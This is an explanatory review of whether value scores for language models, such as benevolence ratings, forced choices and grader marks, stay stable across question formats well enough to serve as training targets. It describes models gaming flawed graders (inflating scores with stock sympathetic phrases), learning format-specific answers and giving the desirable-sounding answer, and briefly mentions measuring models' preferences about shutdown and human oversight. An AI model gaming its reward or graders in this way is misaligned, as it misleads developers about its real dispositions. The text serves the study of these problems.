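# Invariance requirements for value scores used as AI training targets

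## What is a value score, and how does it become a training target?

A value score is a number that summarises how strongly a language model's answers or actions express a value such as honesty or benevolence. A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. Its developer first trains it on a very large body of text, then adjusts it to follow instructions and behave as intended. Researchers use value scores to assess the result of this training. Some also use the score as a training target, so that the model learns to give answers that raise it.

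Most of the methods come from psychometrics, the science of measuring psychological attributes that nobody can observe directly. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) surveys attempts to apply it to language models. It uses words like "value" for systematic patterns in a model's output and leaves open whether anything lies behind them. A common starting point is the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges ten basic values in a circle. Neighbouring values have compatible aims, and values on opposite sides conflict (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026, *Teaching Values to Machines*). Benevolence, which in this theory means care for the welfare of people one is close to, lies across the circle from achievement and power. It is a convenient example because researchers have measured it, or something very close to it, in all the usual ways.

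### Three scores for benevolence

The oldest way to get a value score is to ask the respondent directly. The Portrait Values Questionnaire, a standard instrument for people, consists of 40 short descriptions of imaginary people, such as somebody who likes to help those around them. The respondent rates how similar they are to each person, from 1 ("not at all like me") to 6 ("very much like me"), and the average over the benevolence descriptions is the benevolence score. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave the questionnaire to ten models and subtracted each model's average answer over all the items from its score on each value. A model that averages 5.5 on benevolence and 4.5 overall therefore gets a benevolence score of +1.0. Without this correction, a model that answers 5 to everything would score as both strongly benevolent and strongly power-seeking.

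Before a model prints a rating, it assigns a probability to each possible rating, and the printed number doesn't show these probabilities. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) uses them for 242 rating items and 106 models. If a model gives 70% to a 5 and 30% to a 6, the average weighted by probability is 5.3, but the printed rating would usually be 5.

Another way is to make the model choose between actions. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) presents a moral dilemma with two possible actions and instructs the model to answer only "Action 1" or "Action 2". The order of the actions varies so that a habit of picking the first one isn't mistaken for a moral preference. Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, used a similar design to measure altruism, which is closely related to benevolence. In one scenario, the model chooses between relaxing on a free Saturday and helping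 a neighbour move house. Each of 24 models answered 17 scenarios three times, and the score was the share of answers that favoured the other person. The average was 65.6%, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. Andric had first tried a version with a balanced middle option, but every model chose it every time, so the test couldn't distinguish between them.

Before a choice can be scored, someone has to decide which values each action represents. In DailyDilemmas, a collection of 1,360 everyday dilemmas, every action carries a list of values. In one dilemma, a woman named Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status. Disclosure is linked to honesty, courage and compassion, among others, and silence to independence and privacy. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) treats a choice to disclose as a preference for the first list over the second. This infers a lot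 from a single choice, because a forced choice measures a value such as benevolence only against the values attached to the alternative. A model that chooses helping a neighbour over a lazy Saturday may not choose helping a colleague over a promotion.

Finally, the model can answer freely, and a grader turns the answer into a number. The grader may be a fixed rule, a second language model, or a reward model, which is a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2025) had models respond to the same 40 portraits in free text, and GPT-4o marked the responses from 0 to 10. *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (2025) instead uses a small classifier, which marks a sentence +1 if it agrees with a value, −1 if it opposes the value and 0 if it does neither. The benevolence score, rescaled to run from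 0 to 1, was 0.61 under a baseline prompt and 0.80 under a prompt meant to steer the model towards benevolence, so a score of this kind describes a model together with its prompt.

Graders can also have a narrower task. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman et al., 2026) examines what models advise people to do. The model answers in its own words, and the grader reports only which of two prewritten actions the answer recommends, if either. The researchers checked 100 of these decisions by hand and agreed with all of them. Such a narrow task leaves little room for the grader's own biases, but the result leaves out everything else in the answer.

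### Disposition, format, reliability, validity

All these numbers are proxies for a disposition, meaning a tendency that shows in many formats and situations, including untested ones. For a language model, a disposition has to be defined by behaviour. A model with a benevolent disposition rates helpful people as like itself, picks the helpful action, gives considerate advice, and shows some consideration during a programming task in which nobody has mentioned benevolence. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) give much the same criterion in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*: a profile that reflects a real trait recurs across items, framings and tasks.

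Format is everything about how a question is asked that should not change the answer: its wording, option order, rating scale, answer type and surrounding prompt. Moving the helpful option from A to B changes only the format, but replacing the neighbour who is moving house with a stranger changes the situation and may justify a different answer. Roughly speaking, a score is invariant if it stays the same when the format changes.

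Psychometricians judge a test by its reliability and its validity. A reliable test gives the same result when repeated, whether next week, with another version of the test or with another rater. A valid test measures what it is meant to measure. A test can be reliable without being valid. Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models a 300-item personality inventory with many reverse-worded items, where agreement shows less of the trait. Five models gave the same number for every item, so they endorsed "I worry about things" exactly as much as "I keep my cool". Such answers are highly repeatable but don't measure personality. Across all 56 models, Meyer and colleagues attribute 81–90% of the variation between models to a lean towards one end of the scale regardless of content, compared with 9–16% among people. These figures concern personality, not values, and 46 of the 56 were open models of modest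 size. The ten proprietary models leaned less, though they did not reach human levels on every trait.

A rough way to check validity is to measure the same thing with two different methods and compare the results. Huang and colleagues did this with the questionnaire and a large set of scenarios in which every option expressed one of Schwartz's values. A model's two value profiles correlated at only 0.32 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlation for human participants was only slightly higher, at 0.41, so weak agreement isn't unique to models.

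Andric found a correlation of 0.36 between self-rated and chosen altruism, with too few models to estimate it precisely, but emphasized another comparison. The models rated themselves at 77.5% of the way up an altruism scale and chose altruistically 65.6% of the time, and Andric concludes that they overestimate their own altruism. This comparison is hard to interpret because a position on a rating scale and a frequency of choices are different units, and because the scenarios had the models advise a friend while the ratings concerned the models themselves. The correlations are better evidence because they do not depend on units. They suggest that a model's self-rating is a poor guide to what it will choose, in which case the two scores cannot both be good measures of one disposition.

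### How each score becomes a target

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. The developer collects prompts and the answers the model should give, then adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more likely.

With a self-rating, the model is trained to imitate a number. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) wrote 594 descriptions of values in everyday life, combined them with differently worded rating questions to make 16,000 examples, and labeled each example with the rating they wanted, from 1 to 6. To lower one value at a time, they labeled every example for that value 1 and kept the model's own ratings for the rest. A developer who wanted more benevolence would label the benevolence examples 6. With a forced choice, the model is trained to imitate the label of the benevolent action.

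With free answers, the developer can keep those the grader scored highly or have another model write suitable ones from scratch. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) does the latter. For each of 66 values, a language model writes answers that fit a written specification of the value, a filter removes the poor ones, and the remaining 5,000 examples are used to train other models.

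In preference optimisation, the developer supplies a preferred answer and a rejected answer for each prompt, and training makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. The best-known variant, direct preference optimisation (DPO), measures the change against a frozen copy of the original model, which discourages the trained model from drifting too far from it. A forced choice already provides a pair of answers. Developers can also make a pair from two ratings (6 preferred to 2) or from two free answers with different marks. Nie and colleagues also trained models this way for comparison, and they created the pairs by having a language model write an opposite for every value description.

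Reinforcement learning trains a model without example answers. The model repeatedly produces answers, the grader scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) outlines the standard version, in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from the comparisons to predict their preferences, and the language model is then trained using those predictions as scores.

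A value score can replace the reward model. This would be absurd with a self-rating, because the reward would equal whatever number the model wrote, and the model would only have to learn to write 6. With a forced choice, the model would earn a point each time it chose the benevolent option's label. If those labels follow a pattern, the model could learn them by rote almost as easily.

A more serious proposal is to train on graded free-form answers. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) generated realistic conversations in twelve domains, including health, law and education. Each conversation targets one of fifteen traits, such as truthfulness or fairness, and comes with criteria for what a good response does and which failures it avoids. The team replaced 5% of an ordinary reinforcement-learning mixture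 with this material. On held-out conversations of the same kind, the trained model scored 0.607, compared with 0.406 for a model given the same amount of ordinary training.

### Describing, choosing and training

A score can describe a model, help someone choose between models, or train one. Huang and colleagues used scores to describe models. Jagadeesh and colleagues first did the same with models already on release, and found that the total rose from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.5 Thinking. A developer could use the same measure to choose which of several candidate versions to release. After comparing the released models, Jagadeesh and colleagues turned the measure into a training reward.

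A score may be accurate enough to describe a model but not to train one, because errors have different effects in the two cases. Suppose a grader's marks are off by about one point, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, without any pattern. Over 100 answers most of this error cancels, and the average is off by only about a tenth of a point, which is usually accurate enough for a description. Using the score to choose between models is riskier. If ten versions of a model are equally benevolent and the developer picks the one with the highest average, the errors will tend to have raised that version's score, overstating its benevolence by about 0.15 points. The overstatement is limited because the developer can choose only from those ten versions.

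Training changes a model's behaviour, producing more of whatever the grader scores highly. Suppose the grader adds an undeserved point to any answer that opens with a sympathetic phrase, and the untrained model opens one answer in fifty that way. When the score is only used to describe the model, this flaw raises the average by 0.02, which nobody would notice. Reinforcement learning makes the phrase more common, because answers that contain it score higher. Once every answer opens with it, the flaw adds a full point to the average, even if the advice that follows hasn't improved.

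Real graders have such flaws. Christian and colleagues used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token answer (a token is a word or a fragment of one) to questions like "What is the greatest thing ever?" The reward models overvalued common tokens, and their scores shifted with the framing of the question. The researchers warn that distortions in reward models may pass into the language models trained with them, although they tested only the reward models.

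Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Taken literally, the law would rule out most of machine learning, since nearly all training aims at a stand-in for what the developer wants, and much of it works. A value score can therefore be a useful target without being perfect, but when training raises the score, the disposition it measures must rise too, even in formats and situations that the training didn't cover. A score can describe a disposition well and still fail this requirement, so a developer must show that the score meets it before training a model to raise the score.

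## What does it mean for a value score to be invariant?

Psychologists who compare countries or age groups need a questionnaire that works the same way in all of them. They call this property measurement invariance. The standard definition comes from the psychometrician William Meredith, who published it in 1993, and Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, apply it to tests of language models:

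F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

X stands for the answers to the questions, which psychometricians call items. ξ (xi) stands for the latent variable, the hidden attribute behind the answers, which here is a disposition such as benevolence. The letter g stands for the respondent's group, F for the probability distribution of the answers, and the vertical bar for "given". In words, if we already know how benevolent a respondent is, knowing their group does not help predict their answers.

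The groups can also be two versions of a questionnaire, one with a scale from 1 to 6 and one with a scale from 6 to 1. If the score is invariant, two equally benevolent models are equally likely to choose "very much like me", whichever version each receives.

Invariance makes scores comparable across groups but does not require them to be equal, as *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2022) emphasises. A considerate model should outscore a callous one in every format. Without invariance, the two could get equal scores despite a real difference between them, because one format may inflate the callous model's score.

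### The factor model and the four levels

Meredith's definition covers the whole distribution of answers, which makes it hard to test. Researchers usually work with a simpler model of each item:

x = τ + λξ + ε

Here x is the answer to one item. The intercept τ (tau) is the expected answer from a respondent whose disposition is zero, which by convention is the average of a reference group. The loading λ (lambda) is how much the answer rises when the disposition rises by one unit. The residual ε (epsilon) covers everything else that affects the answer, including chance.

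Suppose an item about helping people has an intercept of 4 and a loading of 0.5. A model of average benevolence should answer 4 on average, and a model two units above the average should answer 5. If a new instruction raises the intercept to 4.5, the average model now scores 4.5, and anyone who compares it with models tested under the old instruction will overrate its benevolence by one unit. If the new instruction instead halves the loading to 0.25, a two-unit difference between models produces a gap of half a point instead of a full point.

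Psychometricians distinguish four levels of invariance, each of which adds a condition to the one above it:

| Level | What must match across groups | What researchers may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The same items measure the same disposition | Nothing yet |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How the disposition varies with something else, such as model size |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | The average disposition of each group |
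| Strict | Also the variance of the residuals | Group averages and, in Meredith's view, individuals |

To test for a level of invariance, researchers fit the factor model to all groups at once, force the relevant numbers to be equal across groups, and check how much worse the model then fits. By a common rule of thumb, the drop in fit is acceptable if the comparative fit index, which normally runs from 0 to 1, falls by no more than about 0.01. Some methodologists also accept partial invariance, where only two items need to have matching loadings and intercepts.

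The types of answers that make up a value score complicate this procedure. Ratings are ordered categories, so the thresholds between them, such as the point at which a respondent moves from a 4 to a 5, also matter. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) treats matching thresholds as the usual standard for comparing the ratings of models and people. Forced choices have only two possible answers, and *Does strict invariance matter?* (Tse, Lai and Zhang, 2023) shows that for such items, scalar invariance does not justify comparing even group averages.

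A developer choosing between two models is comparing individuals, which is even harder. *Beyond Scalar Invariance* (Sočan, 2026) shows that two respondents with the same total score can have different expected dispositions even under strict invariance. Every score includes some random error, so the best estimate for each respondent is closer to their own group's average than their score is. If the test is equally reliable in both groups, the two estimates differ by κ(1 − ω), where κ (kappa) is the difference between the group averages and ω (omega) is the share of the variance in total scores that comes from the disposition. With group averages half a standard deviation apart and an ω of 0.8, the difference is a tenth of a standard deviation, which Sočan considers negligible. A reliable test therefore largely removes this problem, but it does not correct mismatched intercepts.

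### When the group is a format or a checkpoint

A study of invariance can compare groups other than populations. Wu, Li and Zumbo count interventions and the same respondents at different times as groups, and Leitgöb and colleagues count methods of data collection. A prompt format therefore counts as a group, and so does a checkpoint, which is a copy of a model that developers save during training.

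The effects of format are easier to study than differences between countries, because the same language model can answer a question in both formats. Its weights are the same each time, so its disposition is too, and any difference in its answers beyond chance is an effect of the format. Sühr and colleagues count this kind of direct experiment among machine learning's advantages over psychology. The same person can't answer as both a Norwegian and a Chilean, so a difference between Norway and Chile may come from the people or from the questionnaire, and researchers need the factor model to separate the two.

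When checkpoints are compared, the disposition is supposed to change, but the relation between disposition and score has to stay constant. Benevolence training should therefore raise ξ and leave τ and λ alone. Suppose the average answer to the item about helping people rises from 4 to 5 during training. Benevolence may have risen by two units, or the intercept may have risen by one point while benevolence stayed the same, because the model learned that this kind of question calls for a high number. The second case would be format-specific learning, a change that appears in the trained format and not in others. *Don't let MI be misunderstood* treats invariance as a question about causes, which suits this case well because training can affect the score through the disposition or by changing the answers directly.

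Sühr and colleagues give a parallel example from MMLU, a widely used knowledge test with 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. Fine-tuning a model on legal questions would raise its average score, but it would be absurd to conclude that its general intelligence had increased. They argue against assuming invariance between models with different fine-tuning.

Adding items in the same format may not reveal the problem. If training raises the answers to all the items in proportion to their loadings, the result is mathematically identical to a rise in the disposition, and the questionnaire will pass an invariance test. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, looked for a comparable failure in the European Social Survey. During the pandemic, nine of the 31 participating countries replaced interviewers with a self-completed questionnaire. Bratt expected reported trust to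 drop in those countries, since people may give less flattering answers without an interviewer, and examined whether an invariance test would detect the mismatch. Bratt concludes that invariance does not guarantee equivalent measurement. For a trained model, the evidence has to include formats that were not used in training.

Factor analysis also needs many respondents, ideally sampled from a known population. Sühr and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what counts as the population of language models. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many derive from a handful of pretrained ones. A developer with one model and a few checkpoints has a far smaller sample.

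### Splitting the variance of a score

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for human tests, makes fewer demands. It treats a score as a sum of effects and estimates how much each effect contributes to the differences between scores. Every model answers in every format, preferably more than once, and the variance of the scores then splits into four parts:

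σ²(score) = σ²(model) + σ²(format) + σ²(model × format) + σ²(residual)

The model part is the variation between models that remains after averaging over formats, and it is the closest thing in the data to a difference in disposition. The format part is the variation that occurs when a format raises or lowers every model's score by the same amount. The model-by-format part occurs when a format affects models' scores differently, for instance because one model tends to pick option A and another does not. The residual is the variation between repeated answers to the same prompt.

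Suppose the variances are 0.20 for models, 0.10 for formats, 0.25 for model-by-format and 0.05 for the residual. The relative coefficient gives the share of the variance in the models' relative standing that comes from lasting differences between them:

relative coefficient = σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + (σ²(model × format) + σ²(residual)) / n]

where n is the number of formats in each model's average. With one format, it is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.30) = 0.40. With five, it is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.06) = 0.77. The format part drops out because it moves all the models together and cannot change their order. It does matter for a fixed pass mark, such as a minimum score for release. The corresponding absolute coefficient, which adds the format part to the error, is 0.33 with one format and 0.71 with five.

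Repeating the question in the same format helps much less. Even unlimited repeats would raise the one-format coefficient only from 0.40 to 0.44, because they remove the residual but not the model-by-format part. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Žatuchin in which going from 1 to 20 repeats raised the coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. *GYROval*'s own benchmark of cultural values illustrates a large format part, since scores moved by more than 20% of the scale while the models kept much the same order.

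These coefficients apply only to formats like the ones in the study. Even a very high coefficient across five variants of a multiple-choice question is weak evidence that the score would hold in free conversation.

The model-by-format part is the most dangerous for training. A format that adds 0.3 to every score does so both before and after training, so the gain is unaffected. Chance errors favour no particular answer, so they slow training down without changing its direction. But training can strengthen a habit that raises one model's score in one format, much as it spread the sympathetic phrase in the earlier example, and this may be easier than changing the disposition. If training in one of five formats raises the score by 0.5 in that format and nowhere else, the average over all five rises by 0.1, which a developer could mistake for a small general improvement.

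A high coefficient before training gives little assurance that gains from training on the score will transfer, meaning that they will appear in formats or tasks outside training. The coefficient describes differences between models that nobody had trained on the score. If the one-format coefficient is 0.40, an existing model that scores one point above average in that format should score about 0.4 points above average across formats. But training can create model-by-format variance that did not exist when the researchers estimated the coefficient, so a coefficient of 0.77 does not imply that 77% of a gain from training will transfer.

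### Agreement between methods

Formats that differ only in wording or option order can share a flaw. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a broader test, which requires measuring at least two attributes with at least two quite different methods. Scores for the same attribute should agree across methods (convergent evidence), and they should agree more closely than scores for different attributes do, even when those come from the same method (discriminant evidence).

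Suppose researchers measure models' benevolence and stimulation (the value Schwartz's theory places on novelty and excitement) by self-rating and by forced choice. Self-rated benevolence correlates at 0.3 with chosen benevolence and at 0.6 with self-rated stimulation. Models that rate themselves highly on one value tend to do so on the other, and the method explains more of the score than the value does. The 0.3 therefore supports the benevolence score less than it would seem to on its own. The weak correlation that Huang and colleagues found between questionnaire and scenario profiles needs the same sort of comparison.

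For a training target, changes in a value score matter more than its level. After training on self-rated benevolence, the model's forced choices should also become more benevolent, and its self-rated stimulation should stay about the same. If both self-ratings rise but its choices do not change, the model has probably just learned to give higher ratings. The comparison value should be chosen carefully because some side effects are expected. Power, for example, should decline somewhat because it lies opposite benevolence.

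Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, reports that correlations of this kind change with the language model, the prompt, the answer format and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. In one of Lin's examples, personality self-ratings had mostly weak correlations with the personality that users perceived in task-based dialogue. In a story-writing task, they correlated to varying degrees with the traits that human raters perceived. An encouraging correlation from one task is therefore weak support for using a score as a training target.

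A finding of "no significant difference" between two sets of scores does not show that they are equivalent, though researchers sometimes offer it as evidence of invariance. A significance test checks whether the data are incompatible with a difference of exactly zero, and data from a small study are compatible with a wide range of differences. Suppose a model scores 0.3 points higher in one format than in another, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.2 to 0.8. The difference is not significant, but the true difference could easily be more than half a point. To show that two formats are equivalent, a developer has to set the largest difference that would be harmless and then show that the data exclude anything larger.

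A model's average scores can also match people's because of how the test is scored. Sühr and colleagues criticise studies that find no significant difference between the average personality scores of models and people. Human averages tend to lie near the middle of the scale, between 2.89 and 3.66 out of 5 in one reference sample. A model that answers 5 to everything also scores near the middle, because its answers to reverse-worded items are flipped from 5 to 1. Such a study would probably have found the same agreement even if the model had no personality.

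### How strict should the requirement be?

Established human surveys rarely meet the exact conditions in the table above, as Leitgöb and colleagues acknowledge. *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* (2023) reports that psychologists rarely test for invariance and that violations are frequent. Bratt analysed answers to questions about trust from 546,954 respondents in 39 countries and found that scalar invariance did not hold across countries. If scalar invariance were a precondition for comparing averages, a good deal of comparative social science would be invalid.

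Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Invariance?*, argue that the precondition is wrong. In their view, much non-invariance comes from the arithmetic of scales with fixed ends. If nearly everybody in one country answers 9 or 10 out of 10, the answers vary little, so the items can't correlate as strongly as in a country where answers spread across the scale. The loadings then differ even if people in both countries understand the questions the same way. They also find that non-invariance does little harm to a score's relations with other variables, and they would judge the score by those relations. Welzel and Inglehart (2015), in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, had already described an index of "emancipative values" whose items may not correlate at all among individuals, although its national averages are strongly linked to other features of the countries.

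Bratt's results give this position some support. Simple country averages correlated at about 0.98 or higher with scores from a method that adjusts for non-invariance, so the adjustment made almost no difference to a descriptive ranking of countries. However, Bratt warns that the simple averages understate the uncertainty, and that one or two countries can have large errors even when the correlation is 0.98. Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023), in *Why full, partial, or approximate measurement invariance are not a prerequisite*, also deny that valid comparisons depend on invariance.

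Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that factor methods for ordered categories already exist and that Welzel and colleagues ignore them when they attribute non-invariance to the ends of the scale. Their more fundamental objection is that a score's relations with other variables cannot replace a test of comparability, because comparing those relations across countries already assumes that the scores are comparable. *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias* supports the reply with simulations and survey data in which bias affects the relations that are supposed to validate a score. Welzel and two of the original co-authors answered in *Against the Mainstream* with a mathematical proof that differences in group averages on closed scales produce non-invariance. Even if the proof is right, it shows only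 that a comparable score can fail the test, not that a biased score is safe to use.

Most of the case for leniency does not carry over to training targets. It relies heavily on averaging, since the idiosyncrasies of thousands of respondents tend to cancel out in a national average. A model's habit in a given format is systematic, so it remains after averaging a thousand answers. Bratt's high correlations also come from a setting in which nobody was optimising the score. Countries do not adjust their citizens' answers to rise in a trust ranking, but training does adjust a model's answers to raise its score. *The mismeasure of culture*, which criticises the routine use of invariance in cross-cultural psychology, traces the requirement to concerns about fairness in high-stakes decisions about individuals. Training resembles those decisions more than it resembles a ranking of countries, because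 an error in a model's score changes what happens to that model.

Successful benevolence training pushes ratings towards 6 and forced choices towards 100%, the ends of their scales. Answers there hardly vary, so loadings shrink for purely arithmetical reasons. A developer who demanded identical loadings at every checkpoint would therefore reject successful training as well as training that only changes answers in the trained format. A more sensible requirement is that a gain in the trained format also appears in untrained formats, within a margin fixed in advance and on tests where scores can still rise.

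The emphasis on external relations is also useful, and it is easier to apply to models than to countries. *The mismeasure of comparability*, a commentary on *The mismeasure of culture*, agrees that invariance should not be a precondition for comparing scores, but doubts that correlations between national scores and outside indices can replace it. Instead of relying on such indices, a developer can give the model tasks in which benevolence would visibly affect its behavior, both before and after training.

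## How much do measured values change with the way the question is put?

Researchers have tested format changes ranging from small ones, such as reversing the order of the options, to large ones, such as replacing a questionnaire with an ordinary conversation. Results usually agree less as the change gets bigger, although a few small changes have surprisingly large effects.

A test of whether wording changes a model's answers needs a baseline, because a model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 285 dilemmas to each of nine models four times. In each dilemma, a person or animal faces little danger while an object is about to be damaged. For example, a dog is standing in five centimetres of water, somebody has dropped an e-book reader into the water, and the model decides which to deal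 with first. GPT-5.6 Sol never switched between the two actions on 92% of the prompts, compared with 25% for MiniMax M3. Many of MiniMax M3's answers would therefore differ between two wordings of the same dilemmas even if the wording had no effect.

### Wording, option order and scale

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave 180 survey questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the four options and, separately, varied whether the model answered with a number or the option's text. Neither change affects what the question means. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average answer often shifted by more than 0.114, which is one standard deviation of the differences between the 15 countries in the survey.

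This is a fairly low bar, since national averages differ much less than individual people do. With four options, 0.114 is about a third of the distance between adjacent answers. But a developer comparing two checkpoints is often looking for a difference of about that size, and reordering the options could produce it.

Measured values also depend on the method used to read the model's answer. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared three common methods on 206 questions from the World Values Survey. The first uses the probability the model assigns to each option's letter, the second uses the probability of the option's full text, and the third samples ten written answers and tallies them. The study also varied the instructions, reversed the letters so that "very important" moved from A to D, and replaced the letters with numbers.

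All three methods gave unstable results. The full-text method was the most stable on average. Written answers were not consistently more stable than letter probabilities, despite earlier claims. Larger models were more stable under every method. Models that were sensitive to changes in the instructions were usually also sensitive to changes in the options, so a quick test with reversed options gives some idea of how a model will react to new instructions.

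Language models treat "A" with a space in front of it as a different token from "A" without one, and reading the wrong token could change more than half of the answers. Shen and colleagues also point out that a method could be perfectly stable but useless if it gave every option the same probability.

Option order is the easiest of these effects to control, because a developer can present every pair of options in both orders. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) did this with 35 configurations, each a model with its settings. Position affected the choices in all 18 configurations that gave enough usable answers. The effect ranged from 11 percentage points away from the first option to 16 points towards it, with a median of 2 points towards it. Averaging over both orders removes a constant bias like this.

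Wording is harder to control because no complete list of paraphrases exists. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 50 versions of the question "Which of these two names do you prefer?" and used them to compare baby names, fictional cities and numbers. For each version, they measured tendencies such as how often a model favoured the name that comes first in the alphabet. All 21 tendencies they examined in Gemini 2.5 Flash varied between wordings by more than chance would explain.

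Some of these effects make sense. When asked which name it "would put first", the model mostly picked the alphabetically earlier one. Others are hard to explain, such as the unusual answers to "Please identify your preferred option among these two names". However, choosing between two baby names is a low-stakes decision, and when a model has no strong preference, the wording can decide its answer. The same rewordings may have less effect on a choice between honesty and profit.

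Experiments by Li and colleagues give some support to this idea. They had two models judge the risks to both sides of a dilemma before choosing, then either paraphrased those judgments or removed any indication of which side was at greater risk. The model dots3-note-prev chose the endangered object in 97% of cases with its original judgments, 91% with the paraphrased ones and 82% with the indication removed. For Qwen3.5-27B, paraphrasing changed the rate by one percentage point, and removing the indication had no detectable effect either.

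In another experiment, the researchers edited rules such as "living beings come before property" that three Qwen models had written in their reasoning. Replacing the rule with a neutral sentence made the models choose the person or animal 10 to 15 points less often, while paraphrasing it did not cause this drop. This is only indirect evidence about rewording a question, because the edits changed the models' own text. When Li and colleagues put the person or animal in real danger, every model chose to help them first in at least 85% of its answers, which is more direct evidence that content matters.

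It isn't always obvious whether a change to the question affects only its format. Khan and colleagues had models rate job application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Switching between four, five and six scale points had an effect of less than 0.1 on all six cultural dimensions. Having the models give reasons before their ratings had an effect of 0.015 on one dimension and 0.77 on another. Changing their role from hiring manager to job applicant or career coach had effects of about 0.3 to 0.4 on three dimensions.

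Khan and colleagues chose the three roles because they should not lead to different views of a letter's quality. This is debatable, since an applicant and a hiring manager may reasonably look for different things. A model that reasons first may also give different scores because it judges better. A developer should decide before seeing the results which differences count as a change of situation, because afterwards it is tempting to explain away every inconvenient difference as one.

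The largest effect came from adding a "no preference" option. Other researchers had reported that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others, and Khan and colleagues also found a ranking of countries when they used a four-point scale without a neutral option. When they added "no preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison, so all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50.

Neither result is clearly right. A forced choice may exaggerate a slight preference, but a neutral option may conceal a real preference by offering a safe answer. A neutral option is also useless for training if the model always picks it, as happened in Andric's first altruism test.

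### Agreement bias

Reversing the options on a rating scale doesn't solve the problem of agreement bias, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. If all the items point in the same direction, this bias looks exactly like the trait the questionnaire is supposed to measure.

Reverse-worded items can separate agreement bias from the value being measured. Suppose a model's answer on a five-point scale is 3 plus its agreement bias plus its benevolence, where average benevolence is 0. One model has a bias of 1 and a benevolence of 0, and another has a bias of 0 and a benevolence of 1. Both answer 4 to "I like to help people". On the reverse-worded item "I rarely go out of my way for others", benevolence is subtracted instead of added, so the first model still answers 4 but the second answers 2. Half the difference between a model's two answers gives its benevolence, and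 their average minus 3 gives its bias.

Once the researcher flips the answers to reverse-worded items, the bias cancels out if those items make up half the total, but half of it remains in the score if they make up only a quarter. Meyer and colleagues could trace most of the variation between models to a lean towards one end of the scale because their inventory had many reverse-worded items. With a lean that large, ranking models on items that all point the same way would mostly rank their response habits.

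The Portrait Values Questionnaire has no reverse-worded items, but subtracting a model's average answer, as Huang and colleagues did, removes a bias that is the same for every item. Neither this correction nor reverse-worded items remove desirability bias, the tendency to endorse whatever sounds admirable. A model with this bias agrees that it likes to help people and disagrees that it rarely goes out of its way for others, just as a benevolent model would.

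To give the admirable answer, a model has to recognise what the item is about, and standard questionnaires make this easy. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave models an item and the definition of a value or trait, and asked whether the item measures it. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.69 and 0.83 on four standard questionnaires, but only 0.09 on realistic requests for advice paired with possible answers.

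The researchers then rewrote 84 items to make their purpose less obvious. For instance, "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". After the rewrite, the trait behind each item explained 24% of the variation in a model's answers to the personality questionnaire, down from 49%. For the values questionnaire, the share fell from 53% to 43%, a smaller drop that could be due to chance. When a model gives similar answers to all the benevolence items, part of the reason may be that the items obviously measure benevolence.

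### Five ways to ask about the same preference

The changes so far leave the basic task largely unchanged. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) varies the task itself while keeping the models and subject matter the same. Hung examined 15 outcomes that a model might have preferences about, including shutdown, human oversight and repetitive work. These are not values in Schwartz's sense, but the measurement problem is the same. Hung tested eight models on every outcome with five instruments, five times each.

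In one instrument, the model chooses between two outcomes, and in another, it predicts which one it will choose. In two more, the model can earn points by taking an option with a drawback, described in numbers in one instrument and in words in the other. The drawback increases step by step until the model stops taking the points. In the last instrument, the model gives an exchange rate between two outcomes.

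Hung used the variance components of generalizability theory to calculate how much of what distinguishes one model's preferences from another's depends on the instrument:

instrument dependence = σ²(model × instrument × outcome) / [σ²(model × instrument × outcome) + σ²(model × outcome)]

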